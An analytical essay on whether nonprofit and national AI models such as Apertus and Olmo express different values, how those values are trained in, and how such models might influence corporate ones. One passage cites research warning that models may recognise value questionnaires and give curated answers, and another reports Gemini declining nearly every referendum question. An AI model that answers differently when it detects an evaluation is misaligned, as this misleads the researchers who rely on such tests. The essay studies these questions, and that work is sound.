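Meta's change of mind did less damage than it might have, because developers could move to Qwen or DeepSeek, and most did. Someone who needs a model with published training data has far fewer alternatives, so losing Olmo would hurt its users more than losing Llama hurt most Llama users. But Olmo's data and code are public, so another team could continue the work if it found the money. Nobody outside Meta can do that with Llama, because Meta never published the training data.

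Public models can also depend on corporate support. Nvidia supplies half of OMAI, and Lambert explains in *Interconnects* that open models help the company commercially by making it less dependent on a few large customers who might design their own chips. In November 2026, he called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for open models in the United States, although he thought the company was still interested in them. If a new chief executive does not share that interest, OMAI, the country's largest fully open project, could lose part of its support for the same reason that Llama's users lost theirs.

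## Whether these models express different values

Nobody seems to have shown that a nonprofit or national model expresses different values because of who governs it. Researchers have compared the values of dozens of models, but hardly any of these studies include Apertus or Olmo. How the Swiss team trained Apertus suggests any difference is modest. The team wrote its own principles, but Llama and Qwen models wrote many of the answers that taught Apertus to follow them, and a Qwen model did the grading.

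Values can enter a model in three ways. In pretraining, the model learns from text which ideas usually go together. In post-training, it learns from examples how to answer and from graded answers which replies to prefer. Finally, its makers can write principles and either train the model to follow them or put them in its system prompt.

### How values entered Apertus and Olmo

EPFL's technical report on Apertus describes a filter for toxic text, which bears more directly on values than the model's best-known data rule, the exclusion of websites that block AI crawlers. The filter covers violence, abuse, and bias about race, gender, religion and disability. The team trained a classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of web documents in each language that scored highest. What counted as toxic depended on the labels in the classifiers' training examples. Romansh is not one of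 the nine languages, so its text did not go through this filter.

Apertus was next trained on about four million example conversations, of which only 226, or one in 18,500, dealt with the Swiss AI Charter. About 450,000 came from Ai2's post-training data for OLMo 2, including 10,800 from the CoCoNot set, which teaches a model when to decline a request. At this stage, Apertus had 48 times as many examples of what Ai2 thinks a model should refuse as of the Swiss charter. The team also filtered out mentions of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so that Apertus would not imitate their models' style or misstate its own origin. But the filter only matches names, so an opinion in one of ChatGPT's answers can get through.

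OLMo 2, from the American charity Ai2, and the Swiss public model both learned to converse partly by imitating ChatGPT's answers. In the Swiss team's version of the OLMo 2 data, almost 300,000 examples are from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, while only about 7,000 are from OASST1, which volunteers wrote. Ai2's own mixture may have had different proportions, because the Swiss team removed examples with unsuitable licences.

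The Swiss charter mattered most in the next stage, preference training, which rewards better answers over worse ones. Only answers to 73,000 of the 453,000 questions, or 16%, were graded on whether they followed it. A Chinese company's model, Qwen3-32B, largely decided which questions these were by picking out controversial ones, whose answers depend on a person's ideology. The team added some from other collections. Qwen agreed with labels from volunteers at the two universities 73% of the time. The volunteers themselves agreed unanimously on only 52% of the questions, so the task is hard.

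For each controversial question, five Llama and Qwen models wrote answers while playing various characters, including one that followed the charter. Apertus, as it stood after the example conversations, wrote ten more. The team scored each answer by averaging Qwen's nine possible grades, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each. If Qwen gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score was 7.4. The reward for an answer depends on how it compares with Apertus's own ten:

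reward = number of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher ÷ 10

An answer that scores 7.4 gets a reward of 0.8 if eight of Apertus's answers scored 7.4 or less. Training then makes Apertus more likely to give answers with high rewards.

This kind of training can only choose among answers written by Llama, Qwen or Apertus, so its effect on values depends on how much those answers differ. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of when models acquire their values, found that the example conversations set a model's values and that widely used preference data hardly changes them afterwards, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. Preference training did change values when the researchers deliberately made the answers express more different values. The Swiss team's use of different characters may have made the answers differ enough to affect the model's values.

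Residents in the Swiss survey cared most about the parts of the charter that any company would also adopt, rather than the most Swiss parts. The respondents who approved of nearly everything also ranked the eleven articles by importance. They put verified facts and sound reasoning clearly first, and also ranked preventing harm and keeping humans in control highly. Supporting fair group decisions, the article closest to Swiss political tradition, ranked among the lowest.

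Surveys like this favour principles that nobody disputes. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different process, with Denmark as its example. The process would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would include the minority's wording next to the majority's, and record who proposed it and why. In the paper's simulation, the text stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. Simulating citizens can't show whether a model trained on such a text would behave differently.

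The system prompt that the Swiss team recommends for chatbots also includes a summary of the charter. LM Studio's *apertus 2509*, the model's page in a desktop app's catalogue, reproduces a prompt with a "Swiss Context" section that tells the model to emphasise consensus-building and federalist principles. Anyone who runs Apertus can delete those lines, so researchers who find a difference in values should check whether it disappears without them.

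### Knowing a culture and sharing its values

Most tests of national models measure only knowledge of a country's customs, which a model can have without endorsing them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, taken from sources such as naturalisation tests and school exams. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came first on the Chinese questions, with 85% against 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But GPT-4o scored 88% on the Korean questions, against 72% for HyperClovaX, made by the Korean company Naver. GPT-4o also beat Typhoon, a Thai adaptation of Llama, on the Thai questions, by 73% to 46%.

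Part of this gap is general capability, since Typhoon has only 8 billion parameters. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate knowledge of a culture from skill in its language. They gave about 80 models general questions and questions about a particular place, both in English and in the local language, for 13 languages. For each model they calculated

knowledge gap = (local-language ability − English ability on local questions) − (local-language ability − English ability on general questions)

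A hypothetical model might do 0.8 worse in Greek than in English on general questions but only 0.2 worse on questions about Greece. Its knowledge gap would be −0.2 − (−0.8) = +0.6, meaning that asking in Greek helps it with Greek subjects, though its weak Greek hides this in the raw scores. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of cases and was larger for models working in the language of their home region, such as Chinese models in Chinese and Emirati ones in Arabic.

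Local training therefore seems to help a model learn about a place. But a model could answer every question about Korean etiquette correctly and still give a Korean user the advice it would give an American. SEA-LION's tests come a little closer to measuring values. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes one that checks whether a model can identify culturally inappropriate requests and replies. This is still a test of knowledge, though, because a model may recognise a taboo without advising users to respect it.

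### Comparisons of values

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about subjects such as family, religion and authority, and researchers can also put these questions to a model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Tao and colleagues, who compared five GPT models with national surveys of this kind. The models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The survey's cultural map usually puts Switzerland in Protestant Europe, so even a model that matched Swiss opinion perfectly might differ little from ChatGPT on these questions.

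Swiss politics allows a finer comparison. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. The analysis used 67 questions, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage. The possible answers count as 0 (no), 25 (rather no), 75 (rather yes) and 100 (yes), and

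agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference ÷ 10,000)

Answering "yes" when the other answer is "rather yes" lowers the agreement score for a question by 6.25 points, while "yes" against "no" lowers it by all 100. All 66 models landed in a narrow area left of the parliamentary centre. The leading models from different families agreed with each other by 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians within a single party. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether it was open predicted its position. The models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, so Apertus was not among them.

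Barmettler also gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums from 2021 to 2026 and asked them to vote. Google's Gemini refused almost every time. Most of the other eight had agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but now agreed most with centrist ones. Mistral's model voted consistently across the four national languages on only half the referendums, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. Grok, from xAI, voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, both progressive and conservative. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result 47 times, perhaps because it had learned the results in training.

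Other experiments find that models differ by where they were developed. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that models from different regions made different moral assessments of political figures, and that American models also differed from one another. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that American and Chinese models reflected the values of their home countries. But *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) found no significant link between a model's region and its political leaning on American topics.

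These results could all be right if developers train their models heavily on a few sensitive subjects, such as particular politicians, but not on ordinary policy questions. If so, researchers should look for a public model's values in its answers on the subjects its charter specifically addresses. The studies mainly compare companies' models, so they provide little evidence about the effects of nonprofit or public governance.

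*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models, including national ones such as SEA-LION and Japan's LLM-jp, could stand in for members of communities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It compared the models' answers with questionnaires and judgments from more than 700 people in those countries. Telling a model which culture to adopt brought its answers closer to those people's answers. But the answers of all the models, including the regional ones, were still further from each community's than those of a random sample of its members.

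This measures how well a model imitates people, not the values it expresses by default. The human data also cast doubt on the idea that each country has a single set of values. On one standard questionnaire, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as countries differed from each other (0.354).

Questionnaires are also a weak guide to behaviour. In Yao and colleagues' data, people's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns that models may recognise a value questionnaire and give curated answers, so it tests the advice they give in realistic scenarios instead. Rankings of models seem more reliable than any one model's score. In *GYROval* (2026), models kept the same order across roles,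 topics and languages even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

The evidence on bias in Apertus itself comes from journalism. In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reporters asked the model to imagine a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, and it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. Asked for a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it described a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. Like ChatGPT, it also used emotional words for women and for gay and bisexual people, and words about competence for men, though it added that every person is unique. Bettina Messmer, one of its main developers, said the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity.

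A handful of prompts can't show whether Apertus is more biased than ChatGPT. But its "Maria Rodriguez" answer probably reflects an American stereotype learned from American web text, since few cleaners in Switzerland come from Puerto Rico.

### Why the differences may be small

Shared web text makes models alike, and Apertus's English web collections all come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many other developers also use. Adding languages may not do much to make models differ. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that multilingual models captured differences in moral views between countries no better than monolingual ones. The models generally made countries' moral views look more alike, and more liberal, than surveys show. The models tested included GPT-2 Large, from 2019, so the result may not hold for Apertus.

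Post-training probably matters more than web text, though. Barmettler cites research in which models started near the political centre after pretraining and moved left when their makers trained them to follow instructions. If that is typical, models resemble each other largely because their makers post-train them in similar ways, often on the output of each other's models. A team that trains its model on ChatGPT's answers to save money also trains it on the judgments in those answers. It is uncertain how much of a teacher model's values a student model picks up, but it could be a lot if example conversations set values that later training rarely changes.

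Adapting a foreign base model leaves even less room for different values. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that Singapore's SEA-LION v4 team continued pretraining Google's Gemma 3 on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on about 100 billion tokens in seven. These amounts are about 3% and 0.7% of the 15 trillion tokens that Apertus trained on. The team can change how the models handle subjects its own post-training covers, but answers on other subjects presumably still reflect Google's or Alibaba's choices. Beltoft and colleagues similarly expect national models in general to default to the norms of frontier companies unless somebody writes a constitution for the models.

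### How to test whether governance makes a difference

If Apertus declined to take sides on the referendum test far more often than GPT-5.4, the charter could explain this. Weak capability could too, because a model that misunderstands a question may also decline to answer. A model that picks at random among Smartvote's four answers averages 50, which looks like moderation. A fair comparison needs a corporate model with similar scores on capability tests, such as an older or smaller Qwen, and several wordings of each question to check that the answers are stable.

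Training several versions of the same model with different rules would give better evidence. Comparing Apertus before and after preference training is not enough, because that stage also changes capability. According to EPFL, it raised the larger Apertus 1.5 model's score on MMLU-Pro from 44% to 57%. All the versions should therefore go through preference training, but with different graders. Outsiders could do this, since the Swiss team publishes its data, code and intermediate versions. The table gives invented results for how often each version declines to take a side on a disputed referendum.

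| Version of Apertus | Declines to take a side |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 45% |
| After training with a general quality grader | 60% |
| After the same training, with grades for following OpenAI's Model Spec | 72% |
| After the same training, with grades for following the Swiss charter | 75% |

Of the 30-point change in this example, 15 points come from preference training in general, 12 from having written rules at all, and three from having the Swiss rules instead of OpenAI's. Only the last three are due to the model's separate governance, but a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 30 to the charter.

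Detecting such a small difference takes a lot of questions. With 48 referendums, the margin of error on a share of 75% is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.12

or 12 points either way. Reducing it to three points would take about 800 questions. Researchers would also have to train each version several times, because two runs with the same rules do not produce identical models.

The best subjects to test are those on which the charter and a company's rules disagree. Contested provisions of the kind Beltoft and colleagues propose would help, because the minority's wording gives researchers an alternative to test. The Swiss team also plans to revise its charter with wider participation. If the revision changed one provision, and the model's answers then changed on that subject but not on others, that would be strong evidence that the people who govern the model can change its values.

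## How a model with few users can affect models with many

Other developers reuse the models, data and methods of nonprofit and national projects, but there is little evidence that this has changed the values of any widely used model. Influence in the opposite direction is easier to find. Companies' models generate much of the data that public teams train on, and most new adaptations start from Qwen.

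### The direct effect

A model's direct effect on the value environment is its share of use multiplied by how differently it behaves from the other models people use:

direct effect = u × (v − w)

Here u is the model's share of use, v is how often it behaves in a certain way, and w is how often the other models do so on average.

Apertus has about 0.2% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. Suppose it also had 0.2% of all AI use, which is generous because their count leaves out closed models. If Apertus declined to take sides on a referendum 90% of the time and the other models did so 40% of the time, its effect would be

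0.002 × (90 − 40) = 0.1 percentage points

If a million people asked about the referendum, 2,000 would ask Apertus. About 1,800 of them would get a neutral answer, compared with 800 if they had asked another model. Apertus would not change the answers the other 998,000 get.

The evidence on Apertus's training also suggests a difference much smaller than 50 points. A difference of three points would change the average by 0.006 percentage points, or 60 people in a million. Even a model that always did the opposite of all the others could move the average by only 0.2 points.

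If a public model changes the behaviour of a popular one, the popular model's much larger share applies instead:

indirect effect = share of the model that changes × size of the change

If a company with 10% of all use changed its model's behaviour by one point because of Apertus, the average across all use would shift by 0.1 points. Apertus's own behaviour would have to differ by 50 points to have the same effect directly. A slight influence on a large developer can therefore have a larger effect than a strong influence on a public model's own users. But the effect includes only changes the company would not have made anyway, and companies have many other reasons to change their models.

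### Reused models and data

The simplest way for a model to affect others is for another developer to build on it, as AI Singapore did when it based one version of SEA-LION on Apertus. It also based versions on Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and those versions are more popular. On AI Singapore's page *SEA-LION v4*, models based on Apertus have 472 of about 7,600 downloads, or 6%, while those based on Qwen have 63%. A newer model, described in AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026), is also based on Qwen.

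Companies can also offer more help to groups that adapt their models. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba's cloud business provided technical support for the Qwen version. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, Google supplied computing infrastructure and training expertise for the Gemma version. The Swiss team, which shares its supercomputer with the rest of Swiss science, can hardly match that support.

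The other well-known project based on Apertus is MeditronFO, a family of medical models. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) trained several models further on the same collection of medical questions and answers. The table shows the larger models' average scores on five medical tests. MedGemma is Google's own medical version of Gemma.

| Model | Before the medical training (%) | After (%) |
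|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 51.5 | 53.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | – | 60.7 |

Apertus gained the most from the extra training but still scored lower than Gemma had before it. A hospital that cared mainly about accuracy would start from Gemma, Google's model. Apertus's advantage is that outsiders can audit everything the medical model learned from, including its original training data.

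Little of this concerns values, and many of the judgments in the medical data come from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the synthetic examples that make up about 64% of the data. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one teacher model brings in that model's style and reasoning biases. A medical version of a Swiss public model has therefore learned to answer patients' questions largely from examples written by an OpenAI model.

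The researchers also added some judgments of their own. Four physicians, who between them had worked in Europe, the United States and several African countries, reviewed the instructions for generating the data. They made sure the data would not dismiss standard care in poor settings as outdated, and they cut phrasing that was too American. These are judgments about which medical practices count as normal, and models trained on the published data will pick them up to some extent. But the physicians checked only three question-and-answer pairs for each template. MeditronFO is also weak evidence that Apertus influences outsiders, because it comes from EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, and the Swiss AI Initiative supported both.

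Example conversations probably pass on values more effectively than base models do. *Value Drifts* put 550 questions on 11 disputed topics to models at different points in their training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. A small Llama model trained on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, became 15 points more likely to support immigration and no more likely to be neutral.

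Ai2 publishes example conversations of this kind. The main collection on its *Tulu 3 datasets* page has 939,000 entries. Apertus was trained partly on Ai2's examples, and MeditronFO's developers mixed in some of the Tülu data so that their models would not forget how to follow instructions. Much of the Ai2 data in Apertus comes from WildChat, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. *Value Drifts* suggests that WildChat makes models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to be neutral.

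For this to matter much globally, a company with many users would have to train on the data. The closest case is Nvidia, which pretrained a model partly on text from BigScience, the volunteer workshop behind BLOOM. But *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists BigScience as one of three sources in one of fifteen categories of data. A model also learns language and facts from pretraining text more than it learns the principles in the workshop's ethical charter.

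National projects take far more from Nvidia than Nvidia takes from them. The German and English model Soofi was trained on almost 1.5 trillion tokens of Nvidia's published data in its second training phase alone, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Another sovereign model was trained on Nvidia data partly written by Qwen and DeepSeek models. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that anyone who publishes a model trained on this data must also comply with requirements in Qwen's and DeepSeek's licences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia also publishes synthetic data on "moral scenarios", so a national team can get a company's examples of moral reasoning for free.

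Independent developers make similar choices. Qwen had 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, and Lambert and Brand put Llama and Gemma at about 10% each, leaving roughly a tenth for all other models, including Mistral, DeepSeek and the public models. In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (2025), Kaffee and Longpre argue that the most widely adopted open models will determine which languages work well and which cultural assumptions AI systems contain. If they are right, Alibaba will have much more influence over these outcomes than Ai2 or the Swiss universities.

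Researchers could test this route with a fairly small experiment. They could train two copies of a small model, one with a public team's example conversations and one without, and ask both the 550 questions. If the answers differed, researchers would still need to find out whether any company with many users trains on those conversations, which nobody has shown.

### Methods and open research

Ai2's best-known contribution is the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), which refers to training in which a program checks the answers. Its paper on Tülu 3, a project to improve the post-training of Llama, introduced the term in late 2024. A year later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025), reasoning models trained this way dominated 2025.

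The method would almost certainly have spread without Ai2. OpenAI released its first reasoning model before the Tülu 3 paper came out. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits DeepSeek's researchers with publishing the practical recipe in 2024 and showing in 2025 that rewarding only the final result can produce strong reasoning. Raschka writes that nearly every major developer released a reasoning model after DeepSeek's R1. Nathan Lambert, who organised the Tülu 3 project, admits that Ai2 was "too slow to react to reasoning models" although it had been doing similar work.

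RLVR also doesn't train a model's opinions on immigration or referendums, because a program can't check whether an opinion is right. It can still have side effects on a model's behavior. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists several, including making models less likely to decline to answer and worse at judging their own certainty. It matters a great deal to users whether a model declines a question it can't answer. But nobody at Ai2 chose these effects, and companies that used the same method under another name would have had them too.

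*Value Drifts* offers further evidence that training methods can affect values by accident. The researchers trained models on the same preference data with three different algorithms. Supportive answers on climate change became 27 points more common with one algorithm, 20 with another and one with the third. The researchers describe the changes from this data as minimal overall, which seems too dismissive of a 27-point change. But developers usually choose an algorithm because it is stable and takes little compute, so its effect on values is weak evidence of its inventors' principles.

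A procedure for deciding what a model should value would be more likely to carry a public body's values to other models. For example, if OpenAI or Google copied the Swiss team's planned revision of its charter and credited it, that would be good evidence for this route. The revision has not happened yet, so there is not much to copy.

In his farewell to Ai2 on Interconnects, Lambert argues that Olmo mattered "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance" because open research "sets the language people use to understand AI" and trains the next generation of researchers. Because Ai2 publishes its whole recipe, other scientists can ask precise questions about how training works. On a recent visit to a leading university, Lambert heard many graduate students say they were building on Olmo. He also thinks society loses something when the only people who can explain a new technology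 work for the companies selling it.

The research that Ai2 lists supports part of this argument. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make progress look greater than it is. Outsiders could not have done this study on Qwen, because Alibaba does not publish the training data. The study would therefore not have happened as published research without a model whose training data is open, though companies may know the same things internally. Other researchers used Olmo models to study demographic bias in clinical applications.

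Many other studies need less openness. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out what access different kinds of research require. A closed model is enough to prove that some model can do a task. Researchers can reliably measure how a model behaves if its weights are downloadable, because they can keep a fixed version, whereas closed models change without warning. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. Only some research into how models work inside also needs the training data or code. A student can therefore use Qwen to measure a model's political views, but needs Olmo or Apertus to trace those views to their source.

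Lambert's argument is weakest in the step from understanding models to changing how they behave. Companies can read a study of bias in Olmo and change nothing in their own models. Lambert thinks the gap between fully open post-training methods and those of the leading laboratories is as wide as it has ever been and still growing, so findings about Olmo may apply less and less to the models most people use. The researchers who left Ai2 for Microsoft took their skills with them, but Microsoft now decides what the models they build should value.

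Lambert's claim is still the most convincing of those about methods and research, because the studies exist and depended on a public model. Showing an effect on values would require a case where a company changed how its model treats some group or subject and cited a study of a fully open model as the reason.

### Setting an example

Apertus shows that a team can respect websites' opt-outs from AI training, publish its data and still produce a usable model. EPFL describes a training technique that makes the model much less likely to repeat its sources word for word. Leaving out the opted-out sites barely lowered scores on Fan and colleagues' general tests, which makes it harder for companies to argue that doing the same would hurt their models too much.

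Apertus has become an example in political debate. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues for a public Canadian AI and says Switzerland "has shown this to be possible". It puts Apertus a year or two behind the major companies' models and considers that "more than adequate for the vast majority of applications". It mainly recommends that Canada copy the public ownership, with public institutions making the decisions.

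Laws that followed Apertus's example are harder to find. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, already required makers of general-purpose models to respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. Swissinfo notes that the Swiss team designed Apertus with the Act in mind, so the law influenced the model. Apertus goes further than the Act by publishing the data itself and honouring opt-outs retroactively. If lawmakers added either requirement and cited Apertus as proof that developers could meet it, that would be clear evidence of influence.

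Companies have mostly moved away from disclosing their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in the period up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39% by 2025. The decline continued despite the examples of BLOOM and Pythia, which were available for most of that time, and Olmo, available from early 2024. The download shares of universities and nonprofits hardly changed, so the fall comes mainly from what companies and individual developers publish, not from people abandoning public models.

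The figures don't show that public examples are useless, though. They end in August 2025, a month before Apertus came out. They also cover every kind of model on Hugging Face, so some of the decline reflects a change in what people download rather than in developers' habits. In the early period, about three quarters of downloads were of models that classify text or index it for search, such as Google's BERT, whose makers usually disclosed their data. People have since moved towards models that generate text and images, whose makers have more commercial reasons for secrecy.

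Nvidia is an exception among the large companies in publishing training data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it published 173 billion tokens of new code, a large collection of post-training data and synthetic legal texts. In one experiment, adding the legal texts to a smaller model's pretraining raised its score on a legal test from 64.6 to 74.7. Ai2 had been publishing its data for longer, and Nvidia helps fund Ai2, so Ai2's example may have influenced Nvidia. But Nvidia had enough reason to give away training data anyway, because it sells the chips that people use to train models.

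Repeating Longpre and colleagues' count only for text-generating models released since September 2025 would show whether disclosure has recovered since Apertus. If it had, researchers would still need to find out why individual companies changed their policies.

### A public option for buyers

A public option is a service that a public body offers alongside private ones, as post offices do alongside courier companies. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* compares AI with energy grids, libraries and broadcasters, and remarks that it is hard to imagine the United Kingdom without the BBC. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* proposes public AI as a counterbalance to corporate AI, not a replacement. Public AI would guarantee everyone access and set an implicit standard for private services. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize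 Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) goes further and suggests that the government could align the two companies' models with democratic values instead of profits.

An alternative limits what a private supplier can charge. A buyer will pay at most

highest price = cost of the best alternative + (value of the private model − value of the alternative)

Suppose a canton values a batch of translations at 100 francs if a closed commercial model produces them and at 80 francs if Apertus does, and running Apertus costs 10 francs. The commercial supplier can then charge up to 10 + (100 − 80) = 30 francs. If Qwen's translations are worth 90 francs and also cost 10, the limit falls to 20. Removing Apertus would then leave the limit at 20, because only the best alternative affects the price.

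The main objection to the public option is that corporate open-weight models already provide most of the competition it would add. In June, open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway cost about a tenth as much as other tokens. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), citing Mozilla, reports that the cost of running open models has fallen between sixfold and fiftyfold in three years. Objecting to a paper that wants more government involvement, Lockwood argues in *The national security case for public AI* that foreign competitors already put pressure on American AI companies. He would like to see a full argument that government would make the industry move faster.

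Advocates of public AI have two good replies. The first is that some buyers won't accept Qwen at any price. A canton that insists on knowing that a model learned only from permitted data can't use Qwen. In the example, the supplier's limit for such a buyer would be 100 francs without Apertus and 30 with it. Ticino's computer centre gave roughly this reason for choosing Apertus, so such buyers exist, though nobody knows how many.

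The second reply is that corporate open-weight models may not always be available, as Meta's change of course after Llama showed. If Alibaba and the other Chinese companies also stopped releasing weights, new public models would be the best free alternative for many more buyers. Public models are partly insurance against this, so they can be worth funding even while corporate open-weight models are available. But they have to stay current. BLOOM, released in 2022, can still be downloaded but is too old to make suppliers lower their prices.

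Neither reply has much effect on models' values. A lower price doesn't change how a model answers questions. To change that, a buyer would have to threaten to switch, for example by telling a supplier to make its chatbot neutral on referendums or lose the contract to Apertus.

Public procurement records could show whether any of this happens. If it does, suppliers would offer lower prices or better terms, such as local hosting or a say over the system prompt, when a public model is a rival bid. Those offers could be compared with offers for similar contracts where the only alternatives were corporate open-weight models. If they are the same, the public option adds nothing to the existing competition.

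### Languages and institutions that companies neglect

A public model can have a large direct effect on a group that other developers ignore, without influencing those developers, because its share of use within that group can be high. If half of the AI use in a cantonal office went through Apertus, and Apertus differed from other models by 50 points on some trait, the average across the office's AI use would shift by 25 points. A more plausible difference of three points would shift it by 1.5 points, which is still 250 times the global effect of a model with the same difference and 0.2% of use.

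Southeast Asia's national models exist largely for this reason. Computer Weekly reports that global models don't account for local cultural contexts or how people there mix English with local languages, as in Singapore's Singlish and Malaysia's Manglish. For institutions, the neglected need may be control rather than language, as with Ticino's in-house translation.

Whether companies would serve these users anyway depends a lot on how many there are. Indonesian and Thai speakers are a large market, and Alibaba says that Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects. Romansh has few speakers, so a company has little reason to collect Romansh text or ask speakers whether the results sound right. The case for public models is therefore strongest for the smallest languages, where those models also have the smallest effect on the global average.

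National programmes may also affect the large models through the companies they work with. TechNode reports that AI Singapore contributed regional datasets and did the evaluation for the Qwen version of SEA-LION. If Alibaba or Google used what they learned to improve the main Qwen or Gemma models, the benefits would reach many more people than SEA-LION does. AI Singapore also publishes the test data for its benchmark of Southeast Asian languages. A benchmark can influence large models at little expense, because companies like to advertise high scores and so have a reason to train for what it tests. But existing benchmarks mostly test knowledge of a culture, so training for them would not necessarily change a model's values.

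Researchers could check for this effect by comparing successive versions of Qwen in languages with and without an active national programme:

programme's effect ≈ gain in covered languages − gain in similar languages without a programme

If scores rose by 12 points in Thai and Burmese and by eight points in comparable African languages, the programme might account for the four-point difference. But Alibaba might have worked on Thai without Singapore's request, to win customers in Thailand. Gains in Burmese would be better evidence of the programme's effect, because Alibaba has less to earn in Myanmar.
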